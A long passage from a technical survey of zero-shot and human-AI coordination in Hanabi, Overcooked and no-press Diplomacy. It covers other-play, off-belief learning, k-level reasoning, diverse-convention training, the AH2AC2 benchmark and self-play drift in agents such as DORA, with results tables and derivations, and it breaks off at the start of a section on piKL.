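### What people think of a learned partner

Siu and colleagues asked in 2021 whether people would like playing Hanabi with a learned agent. Twenty-nine adults each played three games with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules, and three with an other-play agent that then had the best cross-play score of any published agent. Participants did not know which agent was which. The researchers expected the learned agent to get higher scores and ratings.

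Participants' scores with the two bots did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but on seven-point scales they favoured SmartBot on all seven questions about preference, trust, skill, reliability, grasp of the game, and how well each side understood the other. Only mental workload showed no clear difference. The 19 more experienced players rated the learned agent's teamwork and their comfort with it much lower than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. One participant complained of the learned agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Another scored 70 points in total with the learned agent and 35 with SmartBot, yet gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference.

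This was a small study of one learned agent, whose training was meant to prevent private codes. Siu and colleagues note that other-play assumes a partner who has trained in a similar way. Human players instead agree on conventions before a game and discuss what went wrong afterwards. Experienced players may have disliked the agent most because they had the most conventions and the agent did not follow them.

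A larger experiment supports the finding that scores are a poor guide to which AI teammates people prefer. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) tested several Hanabi agents with 241 people. The team's final score predicted their preferences less well than measures such as how diverse an agent's actions were and how well it teamed with other AI agents. Cross-play may therefore help predict how much people will like an agent, even if it overstates the score they will get with it.

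### Where human and agent conventions differ

A low cross-play score shows that two agents' conventions clash, but it does not identify the conventions. Fukushima and Puphal use a more direct measure, called the convention gap. For every card played, they calculate the exact probability that the play will fail, given the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. The gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate. In their illustration, five plays have failure probabilities of 40, 40, 40, 20 and 60 percent, which average 40 percent. One of the five fails, a rate of 20 percent, so the gap is 20 percentage points. A positive gap suggests that the players got information from something other than the literal hints, but it could also arise without any agreed code if partners tend to give hints about playable cards.

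The researchers compared 425 human games from the website hanab.live with games by five levels of agents. The level-1 agents learned to take hints literally, and each later level learned to interpret hints as if they came from the level below. The gap rose from 1.57 points at level 1 to 21.68 at level 5, and it was 26.16 for people. People averaged 18.52 points per game and level 5 averaged 24.16, so the larger gap does not mean that people played better.

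People and agents share the most common convention, that a colour hint marks a card as playable. When level-5 agents played a card immediately after a colour hint pointed it out, the literal failure probability averaged 41.1 percent, but only 0.8 percent of the plays failed. The gap was almost the same for people.

The largest difference is in a human convention called the finesse, in which a player gives a hint about one card to get their partner to play a different one. People sometimes played a card that no hint had touched, immediately after a colour hint about another card. Based on the literal content of the hints, these plays had a 69.6 percent chance of failing, but only 5.7 percent of them did. Level-5 agents rarely made such plays, and the gap between their expected and actual failure rates was small.

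A finesse looks as arbitrary to an outsider as an agent's rule that "red" means "play your leftmost card". People can use it with strangers because the hanab.live community publishes and teaches its conventions. Pairs of near-strangers in the data had a gap of 22.1 points, about the same as level-5 agents playing with copies of themselves. These players were trained hobbyists, and a person who had just learned the rules would probably misread a finesse too.

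A convention can also lower a pair's score when only one partner has it. When level-5 agents immediately played a card after a colour hint from a level-1 agent, the play failed 13.3 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent when the hint came from a copy of themselves. They read a meaning into the hint that the level-1 agent had not intended. These mixed pairs averaged 19.33 points, less than the 21.09 that level-1 agents scored with copies of themselves.

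It is also hard to remove a convention by banning one signal. When the researchers stopped level-5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint about it, the agents played many of those cards a turn later, and their score fell by only 2.03 points. The score fell by 5.77 points when the researchers banned the play of any card known only by its colour.

### What a clone of human play preserves

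Testing agents with people is slow, so researchers often use clones, which are models trained to imitate human players. Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 human games and measured which conventions it kept. Two copies of the clone scored zero in every game together, so they paired it with a level-5 partner to measure its plays.

| Situation | Gap for people | Gap for their clone |
|---|---|---|
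| Card played after a colour hint about another card | +61.3 | −5.7 |
| Newest card played with no hint about it | +48.8 | −32.0 |

The clone kept the common colour-hint convention, with a gap of 59.9 points for newest cards played immediately after a hint about them. But it lost the rarer conventions that set people apart from the agents. When it played a newest card without a hint, it failed 95.5 percent of the time. It had learned that people sometimes make this play, but it hadn't learned when the play is safe.

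A clone of level-5 play, trained on the same amount of data, kept most of its source's conventions, so the training method was not the only problem. The human conventions that disappeared were rare in the data. Larger clones may do better, such as those in the AH2AC2 benchmark, which learned from 147,621 games and then had further training. Fukushima and Puphal did not test those clones. An agent that plays well with a small clone could still fail with people in the situations where human conventions matter most.

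### Could people learn the agent's code?

People can adapt to an agent that does not adapt to them. In Overcooked, human players noticed that the self-play agent kept to one route to the serving counter, and they learned to stay out of its way. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this adaptation is why self-play agents did better with real people than with a clone of human players, which could not adapt.

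Hanabi is harder to learn this way, because a person can see what the agent does but not what it meant, and three wrong guesses end the game. Siu and colleagues found higher scores in the second set of games than in the first, but participants changed bots between the sets, so the improvement cannot come from learning one bot's conventions. The improvement from game to game with the same bot fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), though three games may be too few to learn a bot's conventions.

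A person who learned one agent's conventions might still have to learn new ones for the next agent. The 12 SAD models played about equally well with their own partners, but most could not interpret one another's conventions. A company that retrained its agent could force users to learn new conventions even if the new version scored no better. Experienced players would also have to set aside the conventions that work with everyone else they play with.

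A written guide could make agents' conventions easier for strangers to learn, as it does for the hanab.live community. Fukushima and Puphal's results suggest that a guide to some agents is possible. A decision tree only four questions deep explained 57 percent of the variation in how level-5 plays turned out compared with the literal prediction. But the tree shows where the agents use conventions, not how to play with them, and conventions from ordinary self-play may be less orderly. People would also need a new guide after each retraining, unless the training method led every run to the same conventions.

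## Finding conventions strangers share without using human data

If a training method led every run to the same conventions, separately trained agents could play together straight away. Researchers call this goal zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with a partner never met in training, with no chance to agree on anything beforehand. In 2020 Hu and colleagues framed it as a problem for engineers who must choose a training method together but can't agree on what their agents will do in each situation. For example, several firms might build self-driving cars that will meet on the road in situations nobody has planned for.

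### Other-play and the odd lever

Their answer, other-play, keeps the self-play loop but changes its objective to

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[ J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)) \right].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of the game's symmetries, the relabellings of its situations and actions that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged, and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy after a randomly chosen relabelling. Hanabi's symmetries are the 120 permutations of its five colours. In each training game, the program draws a separate permutation for each player, so one player's red may be the other's blue. A code in which "red" alone means "play your leftmost card" then stops working, so training doesn't reward it.

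In the lever game, two strangers each pull one of ten levers, and both earn 1 if they pull the same one. Nothing distinguishes the levers, so the strangers match one time in ten and earn 0.1 on average. If matching on one of the levers earns 0.9 instead of 1, two copies trained by self-play still settle on one of the other nine, since that earns them 1. When an agent trained this way plays with a partner from another training run, they match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average.

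Under other-play, an agent that always pulls lever 3 has an expected payoff of 0.11 even in training, because relabelling may have turned its partner's lever 3 into any of the nine equal-paying levers. No relabelling can move the 0.9 lever, because its payoff is different, so pulling it earns 0.9 with every partner. Other-play therefore chooses this lever, which self-play would never choose.

Hu and colleagues prove that if one player uses other-play, the partner can do no better than to use it too. The guarantee does not cover a partner who chose a policy in some other way, as people do. Other-play also needs the game to have an option that stands out from the rest, like the odd lever. In the driving game, swapping left and right is a symmetry, so other-play swaps the partner's "left" and "right" half the time, and every policy has an expected payoff of 0.5.

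In Hanabi, adding other-play to SAD raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, and adding the card-prediction task as well raised it to 22.07. However, other-play's colour shuffling has no effect on a code that treats all colours alike. In one run, for example, the agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

### Learning the symmetries from play

Other-play also has to be given the game's symmetries. These are easy to specify in Hanabi, but finding them automatically in a large game can be computationally infeasible. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, instead learn relabellings from trained agents. They look for any relabelling that turns one top-scoring self-play policy into another, even if it changes the rules. This set is larger than the game's own symmetries, so it can also rule out codes that colour shuffling misses.

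In the 2025 Hanabi experiment, each of five agents trained six self-play policies, then tried 64 randomly chosen swaps of two actions. For each swap, a neural network learned to relabel what the players saw so that the altered policies still scored well. The agent kept the 11 relabellings that best preserved the score and used them for other-play. These agents averaged 21.64 in cross-play, compared with 8.61 for agents given all 120 colour permutations and 4.02 for plain self-play. But the 2020 other-play agents, which used a different learning algorithm, had reached 22.07 with colour permutations. The 2025 result is therefore stronger evidence that agents can do without a list of symmetries than that learned symmetries work better than listed ones.

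The results were less encouraging in a newer version of Overcooked. Average cross-play scores rose from 6.7 to 15.8, but the agents' scores with copies of themselves fell from 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores narrowed mainly because of this drop.

Relabelling also fails to settle some conventions. Suppose two players each choose between two levers, and then choose again. If they matched the first time, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Renaming the levers does not turn "repeat" into "switch", so one run can learn the first plan and another run the second. Muglich and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that their results depend heavily on the policies from which they learn the relabellings.

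### Off-belief learning

A private code needs a listener who reads more into a signal than its literal content. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, prevent this by fixing how the listener interprets past moves. At each step, the agent acts as if all earlier moves had come from a fixed policy $\pi_0$ and all later moves will come from the policy it is learning, $\pi_1$. It values an action $a$, after seeing the history $h$, as

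$$Q(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim B_{\pi_0}(h)}\left[\text{reward from taking } a \text{ in } s \text{ if everyone then follows } \pi_1\right],$$

where $B_{\pi_0}(h)$ gives the probability of each hidden situation $s$, such as the cards in the agent's own hand, if everyone had followed $\pi_0$ so far. The usual choice for $\pi_0$ is a player who acts at random. Such a player would hint "red" regardless of whether the red card was playable, so the hint conveys only that the card is red.

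The Cat and Dog game shows the effect of this rule. Alice can see whether an animal is a cat or a dog, and Bob cannot. Alice can signal without penalty by turning a light on or leaving it off, remove a barrier for a penalty of 5 so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for a reward of 1. If the game goes on, Bob can quit for a reward of 0.5 or guess the animal, which gains 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. They share all rewards and penalties.

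Off-belief learning solves the game from the end backwards:

1. If Alice uses the light, Bob assumes she chose her signal at random, so the animal is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Guessing would earn 0 on average, so he takes 0.5.
2. If Alice removes the barrier, Bob sees the animal and guesses correctly, earning 10.
3. Alice expects these replies. Using the light is worth 0.5, ending the game is worth 1, and removing the barrier is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so she removes the barrier.

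Self-play agents earn 10 every time with their own copies because they agree on a code such as "on means dog". But when Hu and colleagues paired agents from ten separate runs, about half the pairs earned 10 and the rest lost 10, for an average of about 0. The off-belief agents earned 5 whether or not their partner came from the same run.

Separate runs of off-belief learning agree because $\pi_0$ fixes the beliefs before training starts, so Bob's reading of Alice's code does not depend on what she has learned. In self-play, her code and his reading shape each other, so either code can emerge. Hu and colleagues prove that once $\pi_0$ and the amount of randomness in the agent's choices are fixed, off-belief learning can produce only one $\pi_1$.

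In Hanabi, an agent trained this way with a random $\pi_0$ averaged 20.92 points when paired with a copy of itself. This score is a useful benchmark for how far two players can get with literal hints alone. The agent could identify both the colour and number of more than 60 percent of the cards it played.

Higher levels can then reintroduce conventions in a controlled way. A level-2 agent takes the level-1 policy as its $\pi_0$, so it assumes that its partner gives hints to share useful facts. If the partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner knows a reason not to make it. Level 3 builds on level 2 in the same way. The five levels of agents that Fukushima and Puphal compared with people follow this pattern.

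The proof that off-belief learning gives a single answer requires players to take turns. If they move at the same time, the designer must impose an order on their moves, and the second player assumes that the first moved at random. In the lever game with the odd lever, this makes each of the nine ordinary levers worth 0.1 to the second player and the odd one worth 0.09. Both players therefore choose at random among the nine and score 0.11 on average, whereas other-play would score 0.9. Off-belief learning also needs a simulator that can continue the game from imagined hands, and it does not capture how people adapt to each other during a game.

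### Reasoning about a partner one level down

K-level reasoning, an older idea from behavioural economics, also starts from a random player. A level-1 agent learns the best response to a random partner, a level-2 agent learns the best response to level 1, and so on. Unlike in off-belief learning, each agent expects its partner to keep playing one level down for the rest of the game. In the Cat and Dog game, a level-1 Alice expects Bob to choose at random among quitting and the two guesses. Removing the barrier would therefore give an expected payoff of only (0.5 + 10 − 10)/3, or about 0.17, even before the penalty for removing it, so she ends the game for 1. Hu and colleagues tested a closely related method, in which each level responds to a mixture of the levels below, and found that the higher levels went straight to private light codes.

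The 2020 other-play work had also tested k-level reasoning in Hanabi, but no level scored above 2.5 in cross-play. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, got much better results by changing the order of training. When they trained five levels one after another, each level adapted too closely to one finished partner. Level 5 averaged 22.77 with the level-4 agent it had learned from, but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. It lost all three lives in 0.4 percent of games with its own partner and about 20 percent with the others.

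They then trained all five levels at once, so each agent's partner kept changing. Early in training the partner was still close to random, so it was risky to read much into its signals. Level 5 now averaged 23.16 with level-4 agents from other runs. Finally, they trained one more agent as a best response to all the levels together.

The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. Colour Bot is an agent whose designers pushed it toward colour hints early in training. The human clone learned from 208,974 games on the website Board Game Arena.

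| Method | With its own copy | Cross-play | With Colour Bot | With the human clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (self-play) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 16.76 |
| Best response to all k-levels | 23.40 | 23.29 | 17.62 | 16.59 |

Other-play agents do well with one another but badly with partners trained by a different rule. Off-belief learning and the k-level method do almost equally well with the clone. Cui and colleagues claimed the best result with the clone, but they list off-belief learning's score as 16.00, while Hu and colleagues report 16.76. The k-level method has the practical advantage of needing neither a list of symmetries nor a special simulator. But it would fail in the lever game, because any of the nine ordinary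 levers is a best response to a random partner.

### Training with many kinds of partner

Another approach is to accept that strangers will have different conventions and prepare an agent for as many of them as possible. Strouse and colleagues introduced one such method, fictitious co-play, in 2021. Designers run self-play many times, save copies of each agent at several stages of training, and then train a new agent to play well with all the copies, including the unskilled early ones. The new agent is ready for a human partner only if some of these copies happen to play like people.

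Separate runs may all find similar conventions, so Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, reward each new convention for being incompatible with earlier ones. The new policy $\pi_n$ maximizes

$$J(\pi_n, \pi_n) - \alpha J(\pi_n, \pi^*) + \beta J_M(\pi_n, \pi^*),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the earlier convention that works best with $\pi_n$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are chosen weights. The first two terms alone have an unwanted solution. A cook in Overcooked can put a plate in an odd place and watch whether the partner picks it up. A copy will, but a partner from an earlier convention won't, and the cook can then stop working to keep their joint score low. The two conventions look different even if they divide the work in the same way. In a simpler game played on a five-position line, agents trained without the third term deliberately stepped off the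 line, at a heavy cost, in 16 percent of games with the earlier convention.

The third term, called mixed-play, removes the incentive for sabotage. The program starts a game by randomly mixing moves from play with a copy and moves from play with the earlier convention. At a random moment it switches to play with a copy, and only the rest of the game counts. An ignored plate is then no longer a reliable sign that sabotage will be rewarded.

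Sarkar and colleagues used eight such conventions to train an Overcooked agent and tested it with 25 people in a ring-shaped kitchen. Its average score was 3.68, compared with 3.25 for an expert human partner, 2.48 for an agent trained without mixed-play and 2.08 for a self-play agent. Twenty of the 25 people played mostly in line with the first convention, the one that plain self-play finds. The self-play agent still scored lowest, so much of the benefit probably came from coping with people who strayed from a convention, as everyone in the study did to some extent.

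Agents trained this way always follow their partner, even if the partner knows a better convention and would switch to it. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) adds training partners that can follow only some conventions. The method sorts a self-play population into conventions according to which agents score well together, trains adaptive partners on random subsets of those conventions, and then trains the final agent with both the fixed and the adaptive partners. The agent learns to try a more valuable convention first and to adopt the partner's convention if the partner does not follow.

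In a 20-round matching game where each convention had a different value, the agent earned about 53 percent of the maximum with adaptive partners, compared with 24 percent for fictitious co-play. With partners who knew only one convention, it earned slightly less than fictitious co-play, 36.6 against 37.4 percent, because it spent three to six rounds trying alternatives. This hurt it more in one version of a manufacturing game, where it finished seven points behind the best method. All these partners were simulated, and the method assumes that a stranger is equally likely to follow any of the conventions it found. That assumption does not hold for human drivers in Britain, who keep to the left.

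### Testing the methods on simulated people

The AH2AC2 benchmark, introduced in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025), tests several of these methods in the same way. To build it, the researchers collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player Hanabi games from hanab.live. They trained clones on these games, then improved them through self-play with a penalty for departing from the original clones' behaviour. This produced four "human proxies", two for two-player games and two for three-player games.

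The extra training made the proxies much more reliable than the clones. The three-player clones scored zero in 66 to 76 percent of games with copies of themselves, while the proxies did so in less than 0.4 percent. The two-player proxies still predicted 63 percent of human moves in games kept out of training, 3 to 8 percentage points less than the clones. They also gave hints about as often as people did and had about as much information on the cards they played.

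The researchers released 3,079 of the games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three, and kept the proxies private so nobody could train against them. Entrants register their experiment in advance and get one run of 1,000 games with the proxies over the internet. A team that loses all its lives scores zero. An optional second task is to predict human moves in unseen games.

These are the average scores published with the benchmark:

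| Method | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | not tested |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Clone improved by penalized self-play | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Plain self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 14.38 |
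| Clone | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| *Proxies with each other* | *22.76* | *20.86* |

Off-belief learning used no human games and beat every method that learned from the 1,858 released ones. One likely reason is that its agents use colour hints the way people most often do. With enough human games, however, learning from them works better than off-belief learning. A best response to a clone trained on the full two-player collection scored 22.59, although the comparison favours this method because the proxies learned from the same games.

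Fictitious co-play did poorly even with 144 partners, taken from four stages of each of 36 training runs. Hanabi allows far more conventions than a small kitchen does, so a population of that size is less likely to include the ones humans use. Other-play had a median score of 19 but an average of about 14, because it did well in many games and failed completely in others.

DeepSeek-R1, a language model, had no special training in Hanabi. It received a written description of each position and, in one version of the test, of the human conventions too. Describing the conventions nearly doubled the model's two-player score, but the model still scored zero in at least half of those games. It had the highest three-player score of any entrant, but the researchers had no three-player version of off-belief learning to compare it with. It also played only 100 games in each test, and its results are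 weak evidence about newer language models.

All the human games in the benchmark follow the H-group conventions, a set of techniques that hanab.live players teach one another. Players combine these techniques in different ways, so the proxies did not learn from a single fixed strategy. But a high score only shows that an agent can play with simulated members of one well-organized community, and it may not predict how well the agent would play with a family at home. Dizdarević and colleagues regard games with people as the real test of whether the proxies are human-like, and leave this to future work.

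## Diplomacy learned from scratch

Hanabi players all share one score. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory, but none can expect to win without help from the others. In the no-press version, they have to arrange that help through their moves alone.

### Orders, support and scoring

*No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu et al., 2019) sets out the rules in detail. The game is played without dice on a map that divides Europe into 75 provinces, 34 of which contain a supply centre. Each player starts with three or four centres and one unit for each, and can build more units by capturing more centres. A player who holds 18 centres wins. Every turn, all players write an order for each of their units and reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, support another unit, or carry an army across water.

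All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles et al., 2020) gives an example. If France orders its army in Paris into Burgundy and Germany orders its army in Munich there too, neither gets in. If a second French army, in Marseille, supports the move, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. But if Italy attacks Marseille, the army there can no longer give support, and France and Germany are again tied at one unit each.

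A unit can support any player's units, but its order must match the move it supports. Suppose France and Italy each have an army next to Munich, which a single German army is defending. If one attacks and the other supports the attack, they drive the German army out. If both attack, all three armies are equally strong and nothing changes. If both give support, nobody attacks. France and Italy are like the two friends choosing between cafés, since each would rather attack and take the centre. They can signal their intentions only through earlier orders, for example by supporting a unit that did not need it.

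Most games do not produce a winner. Draws ended 60 percent of the human games that Paquette and colleagues collected. Researchers often score a draw by the sum-of-squares rule, which gives player $i$

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2},$$

where $C_i$ is the number of centres the player holds. A player with 10 centres against six players with 4 each scores $100/(100 + 6 \times 16) = 100/196$, or about 0.51. Each of the others scores 16/196, or about 0.08.

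The seven scores always add up to 1, but the minimax guarantee fails because with more than two players, some can gain together at another's expense. If two of the players with 4 centres each take one from the leader, their scores each rise from 0.08 to 0.14, while the leader's falls from 0.51 to 0.36.

Self-play worked in six-player poker, which also has a fixed total to divide. Anthony and colleagues point out that poker players often fold until only two remain, and that the rules forbid collusion. In Diplomacy, two-player situations are rare and alliances are crucial.

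### Early attempts that started from human games

Paquette and colleagues trained a behavioural clone called DipNet on their collection of more than 150,000 human games, then trained it further through self-play, with one network controlling all seven powers. They compared the two versions by playing one copy of one against six copies of the other. The self-play version won 14.0 percent of its games against six clones, while the clone won 6.2 percent against six self-play agents. The two versions had similar ratings in mixed games.

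Self-play also changed how the agents cooperated. The researchers measured how often support for another player's unit was effective, meaning that the move or defence would have failed without it. Support was effective 10.2 percent of the time for the clone and 5.3 percent for the self-play version, though the self-play version gave it more often. In human games, the figure was 7.7 percent without messages and 23.6 percent with private messages.

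Anthony and colleagues tried the same learning algorithm with a better network and again found no significant improvement. Their own method trained each new policy to respond well to past versions of itself, and drew half of the moves it considered from the original clone. Their best agent averaged a score of 19.4 percent against six DipNets, where an equally strong player would average 14.3 percent (one seventh). A single DipNet against six of their agents averaged 0.8 percent. Agents from separate training runs scored 12.7 percent when playing one another, so they remained fairly compatible.

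*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes SearchBot, an agent that learned from human games and then searched one turn ahead for an approximate equilibrium. This was enough to reach human-level play.

### DORA's training loop

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained DORA without human games. The agent has a policy network, which proposes moves, and a value network, which estimates each player's final score from a position. Here a "move" means a full set of orders for one player's units. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ of these to choose from, so the agent can examine only a tiny fraction. It goes through these steps each turn:

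1. Propose moves. The policy network samples 250 moves for each player and keeps the 50 most likely.
2. Find an approximate equilibrium. The program treats the turn as a small game in which players choose among these moves, and the value network scores the resulting positions. It runs 256 rounds of regret matching, which favours moves that would have done better in earlier rounds.
3. Look for better moves. The program takes a player's likely moves and changes the orders of a few neighbouring units to create up to 1,000 alternatives. If the best of them improves that player's expected score by more than a set margin, the program adds it and computes the equilibrium again. This method, called double oracle, gives DORA part of its name.
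4. Play. Each player samples a move from the equilibrium, with an occasional random choice among the proposals.
5. Train. The policy network learns to predict the equilibrium's move probabilities. The value network learns to predict $r(s) + \gamma \sum_a \sigma(a) V(f(s,a))$, where $s$ is the current position, $r(s)$ is any reward received there, $\gamma$ is a discount on future rewards, $\sigma(a)$ is the equilibrium probability of the combination of moves $a$, and $V(f(s,a))$ is the estimated value of the position that follows.

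Without the third step, the agent could miss a strong move indefinitely, because a move that the policy network never proposes cannot enter the equilibrium. In one game, an early version of the agent played France and treated its army in Austrian territory as safe. Austria had more than 4 million valid moves, two of which would force the army out. Human players quickly found those two moves, and the final version of DORA finds them too.

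Regret matching is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with seven players, but Bakhtin and colleagues used it because it had worked in six-player poker and in SearchBot.

### Superhuman with two players

The researchers first tested DORA on France against Austria, a popular two-player variant with otherwise the same rules. Five leading players, including the top-ranked one, could practise against it as much as they liked before their official games. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73 percent as France, which is harder to play. Its overall average, corrected for luck in its random choices, was 78 percent.

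An unbeatable policy was a sound target for self-play in this variant. DORA played well enough to beat experts but was still far from unbeatable. When the researchers trained another agent solely to beat it, that agent won 90.5 percent of the time.

### Seven players and incompatible agents

In the full game, the researchers compared DORA with DipNet, SearchBot and HumanDNVI-NPU. HumanDNVI-NPU used a similar self-play loop but started from networks trained on human games, and during training it considered only moves that the original human-imitation network proposed. The table gives the average score, in percent, of one agent playing against six copies of another. Equally strong players would average 14.3%.

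| One agent | Six DipNets | Six SearchBots | Six DORAs | Six HumanDNVI-NPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| SearchBot | 49.4 | – | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| DORA | 22.8 | 11.0 | – | 2.2 |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 45.6 | 36.3 | 3.2 | – |

A lone SearchBot scores almost nothing against six DORAs, yet a lone DORA scores below average against six SearchBots. DORA can beat weaker human-like players such as DipNet, against which it scored 22.8 percent, but SearchBot scored more than twice as much against the same opponents. In a later 200-game tournament with people, DORA ranked 32nd.

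Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the game has several equilibria and that DORA learned one that human players do not use. Copies of DORA could then coordinate who attacks and who supports, but an outsider's orders would not match theirs.

### Different conventions or too little training?

DORA might instead have needed more training. Its seven-player version used a smaller network than the two-player one, although the games were four to five times longer and each equilibrium took about three times as much computation. Another experiment suggests that DORA had not finished finding good moves. An agent trained from scratch without double oracle scored 3.5 percent among six SearchBots after 300,000 updates. A further 60,000 updates with double oracle raised its score to 8.0 percent.

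Expert players also saw plain mistakes. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues asked three experts to review games by several agents without knowing which agent was which. One said that DORA "seems to misjudge what humans are likely to do", which fits the idea that it had learned conventions humans don't share. Another said that it made easily avoidable blunders even when working alone, so it may also have been a weak player.

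But weakness does not explain both scores. The rating model that Bakhtin and colleagues used in 2022 assumes that a player's expected share of the score is proportional to a single measure of strength. Under that assumption, SearchBot's 1.1 percent against six DORAs implies that DORA is about 15 times as strong as SearchBot. One DORA against six SearchBots should then score $15/(15+6)$, or 71 percent, but it scored 11 percent.

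The best evidence for incompatible conventions comes from a second DORA that the researchers trained from a different random starting point. One agent from the original run scored 7.5 percent among six from the new run, and one from the new run scored 3.2 percent among six from the original. Both did badly as outsiders, like the Hanabi agents from separate runs. Equally undertrained but compatible agents would each have scored about 14.3 percent, and a stronger agent should have scored more than that among six copies of a weaker one.

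These results show that the runs were incompatible, but not that each had reached an equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues did not measure how much a seven-player DORA agent could gain by changing its policy, and the two-player version was easy to exploit. A lone agent may also play badly because six unfamiliar opponents lead it into positions it rarely saw in training. Undertraining probably explains some of DORA's poor results with human-like agents, but agents from separate runs could fail with each other only if they had learned to expect different behavior from other players.

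### Drift after a human start

A human starting point might seem to solve this problem, since the agent would begin with human conventions and only need to improve on them. Bakhtin and colleagues tested this with two agents that started from human games. HumanDNVI updated its proposals as it learned, while HumanDNVI-NPU kept using the clone's proposals during training. These are their average scores, in percent, at different stages:

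| Agent | Training updates | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanDNVI | 100,000 | 30.6 | 20.5 |
| HumanDNVI | 300,000 | 25.3 | 18.6 |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 50,000 | 45.6 | 36.3 |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 100,000 | 41.4 | 34.3 |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 300,000 | 35.9 | 28.4 |

Both agents remained well above average, but their scores fell as training continued. Some of the differences are small compared with the standard errors of 2 to 3 points, though the drop for HumanDNVI-NPU between 50,000 and 300,000 updates is larger. Keeping the human proposals helped a great deal but did not stop the decline.

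In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues also tested for the drift directly by retraining DORA and a version of HumanDNVI and checking how well the agents' policies predicted orders in about 630 human games held out of the clone's training data. Both agents diverged from human play as training went on.

Starting from human play affects only where the search for a better policy begins. If all seven copies of the agent then adopt a new convention for who attacks and who supports, none of them loses anything by abandoning the human one.

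The self-play score doesn't show whether the agents play like people. Seven copies of an agent always divide a total score of 1, so their average is one seventh however they play. Stopping training early gave the best results, but only matches against opponents trained on human games revealed this.

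## Planning that is penalized for leaving human play

Self-play gives agents no reason to keep human conventions, even when they start with them. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced piKL, a method that gives agents a reason by penalizing departures from an anchor policy cloned from human games. The agent can still make a move that people rarely make, but only if the move gains enough to outweigh the penalty.

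### The cost of an unusual move

Under piKL, player $i$ chooses a policy $\pi_i$ to maximize

$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i),$$

where $u_i$ is the player's expected payoff, $\tau_i$ is the anchor policy and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If $\lambda$ is zero, only the payoff counts. If $\lambda$ is very large, the player does best by copying the anchor.

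When the other players' policies are fixed, the best policy has a simple formula. Let $Q(a)$ be the expected payoff of action $a$. Raising $\pi(a)$ slightly changes the objective at a rate of

$$Q(a) - \lambda \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)} - \lambda.$$

At the best policy, this rate is the same for every action, because otherwise the player could gain by shifting probability from one action to another. So $\ln(\pi(a)/\tau(a))$ equals $Q(a)/\lambda$ plus a constant, which gives

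$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a) \exp\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

Suppose a player has three possible moves, worth 1, 0.8 and 0.2. People choose the first 5 percent of the time, the second 60 percent and the third 35 percent. The formula gives these policies:

| $\lambda$ | First move | Second move | Third move | Expected payoff | KL from agent to anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor alone | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0 |
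| 1 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

At $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent has almost stopped making the bad third move but still makes the popular second move more often than the first, which is the best. The first move becomes the most likely only when $\lambda$ falls below about 0.08.

In a real game, the value of each move depends on what the other players do, and they are choosing policies too. For Diplomacy, piKL therefore runs a modified version of hedge each turn. In round $t$ the player uses

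$$\pi^t(a) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q^{t-1}(a) + \lambda \ln \tau(a)}{\kappa_{t-1} + \lambda}\right),$$

where $Q^{t-1}(a)$ is the average payoff that $a$ would have earned so far and $\kappa$ is hedge's falling temperature. As $\kappa$ approaches zero, this becomes the formula above.

### How a penalty can select a convention

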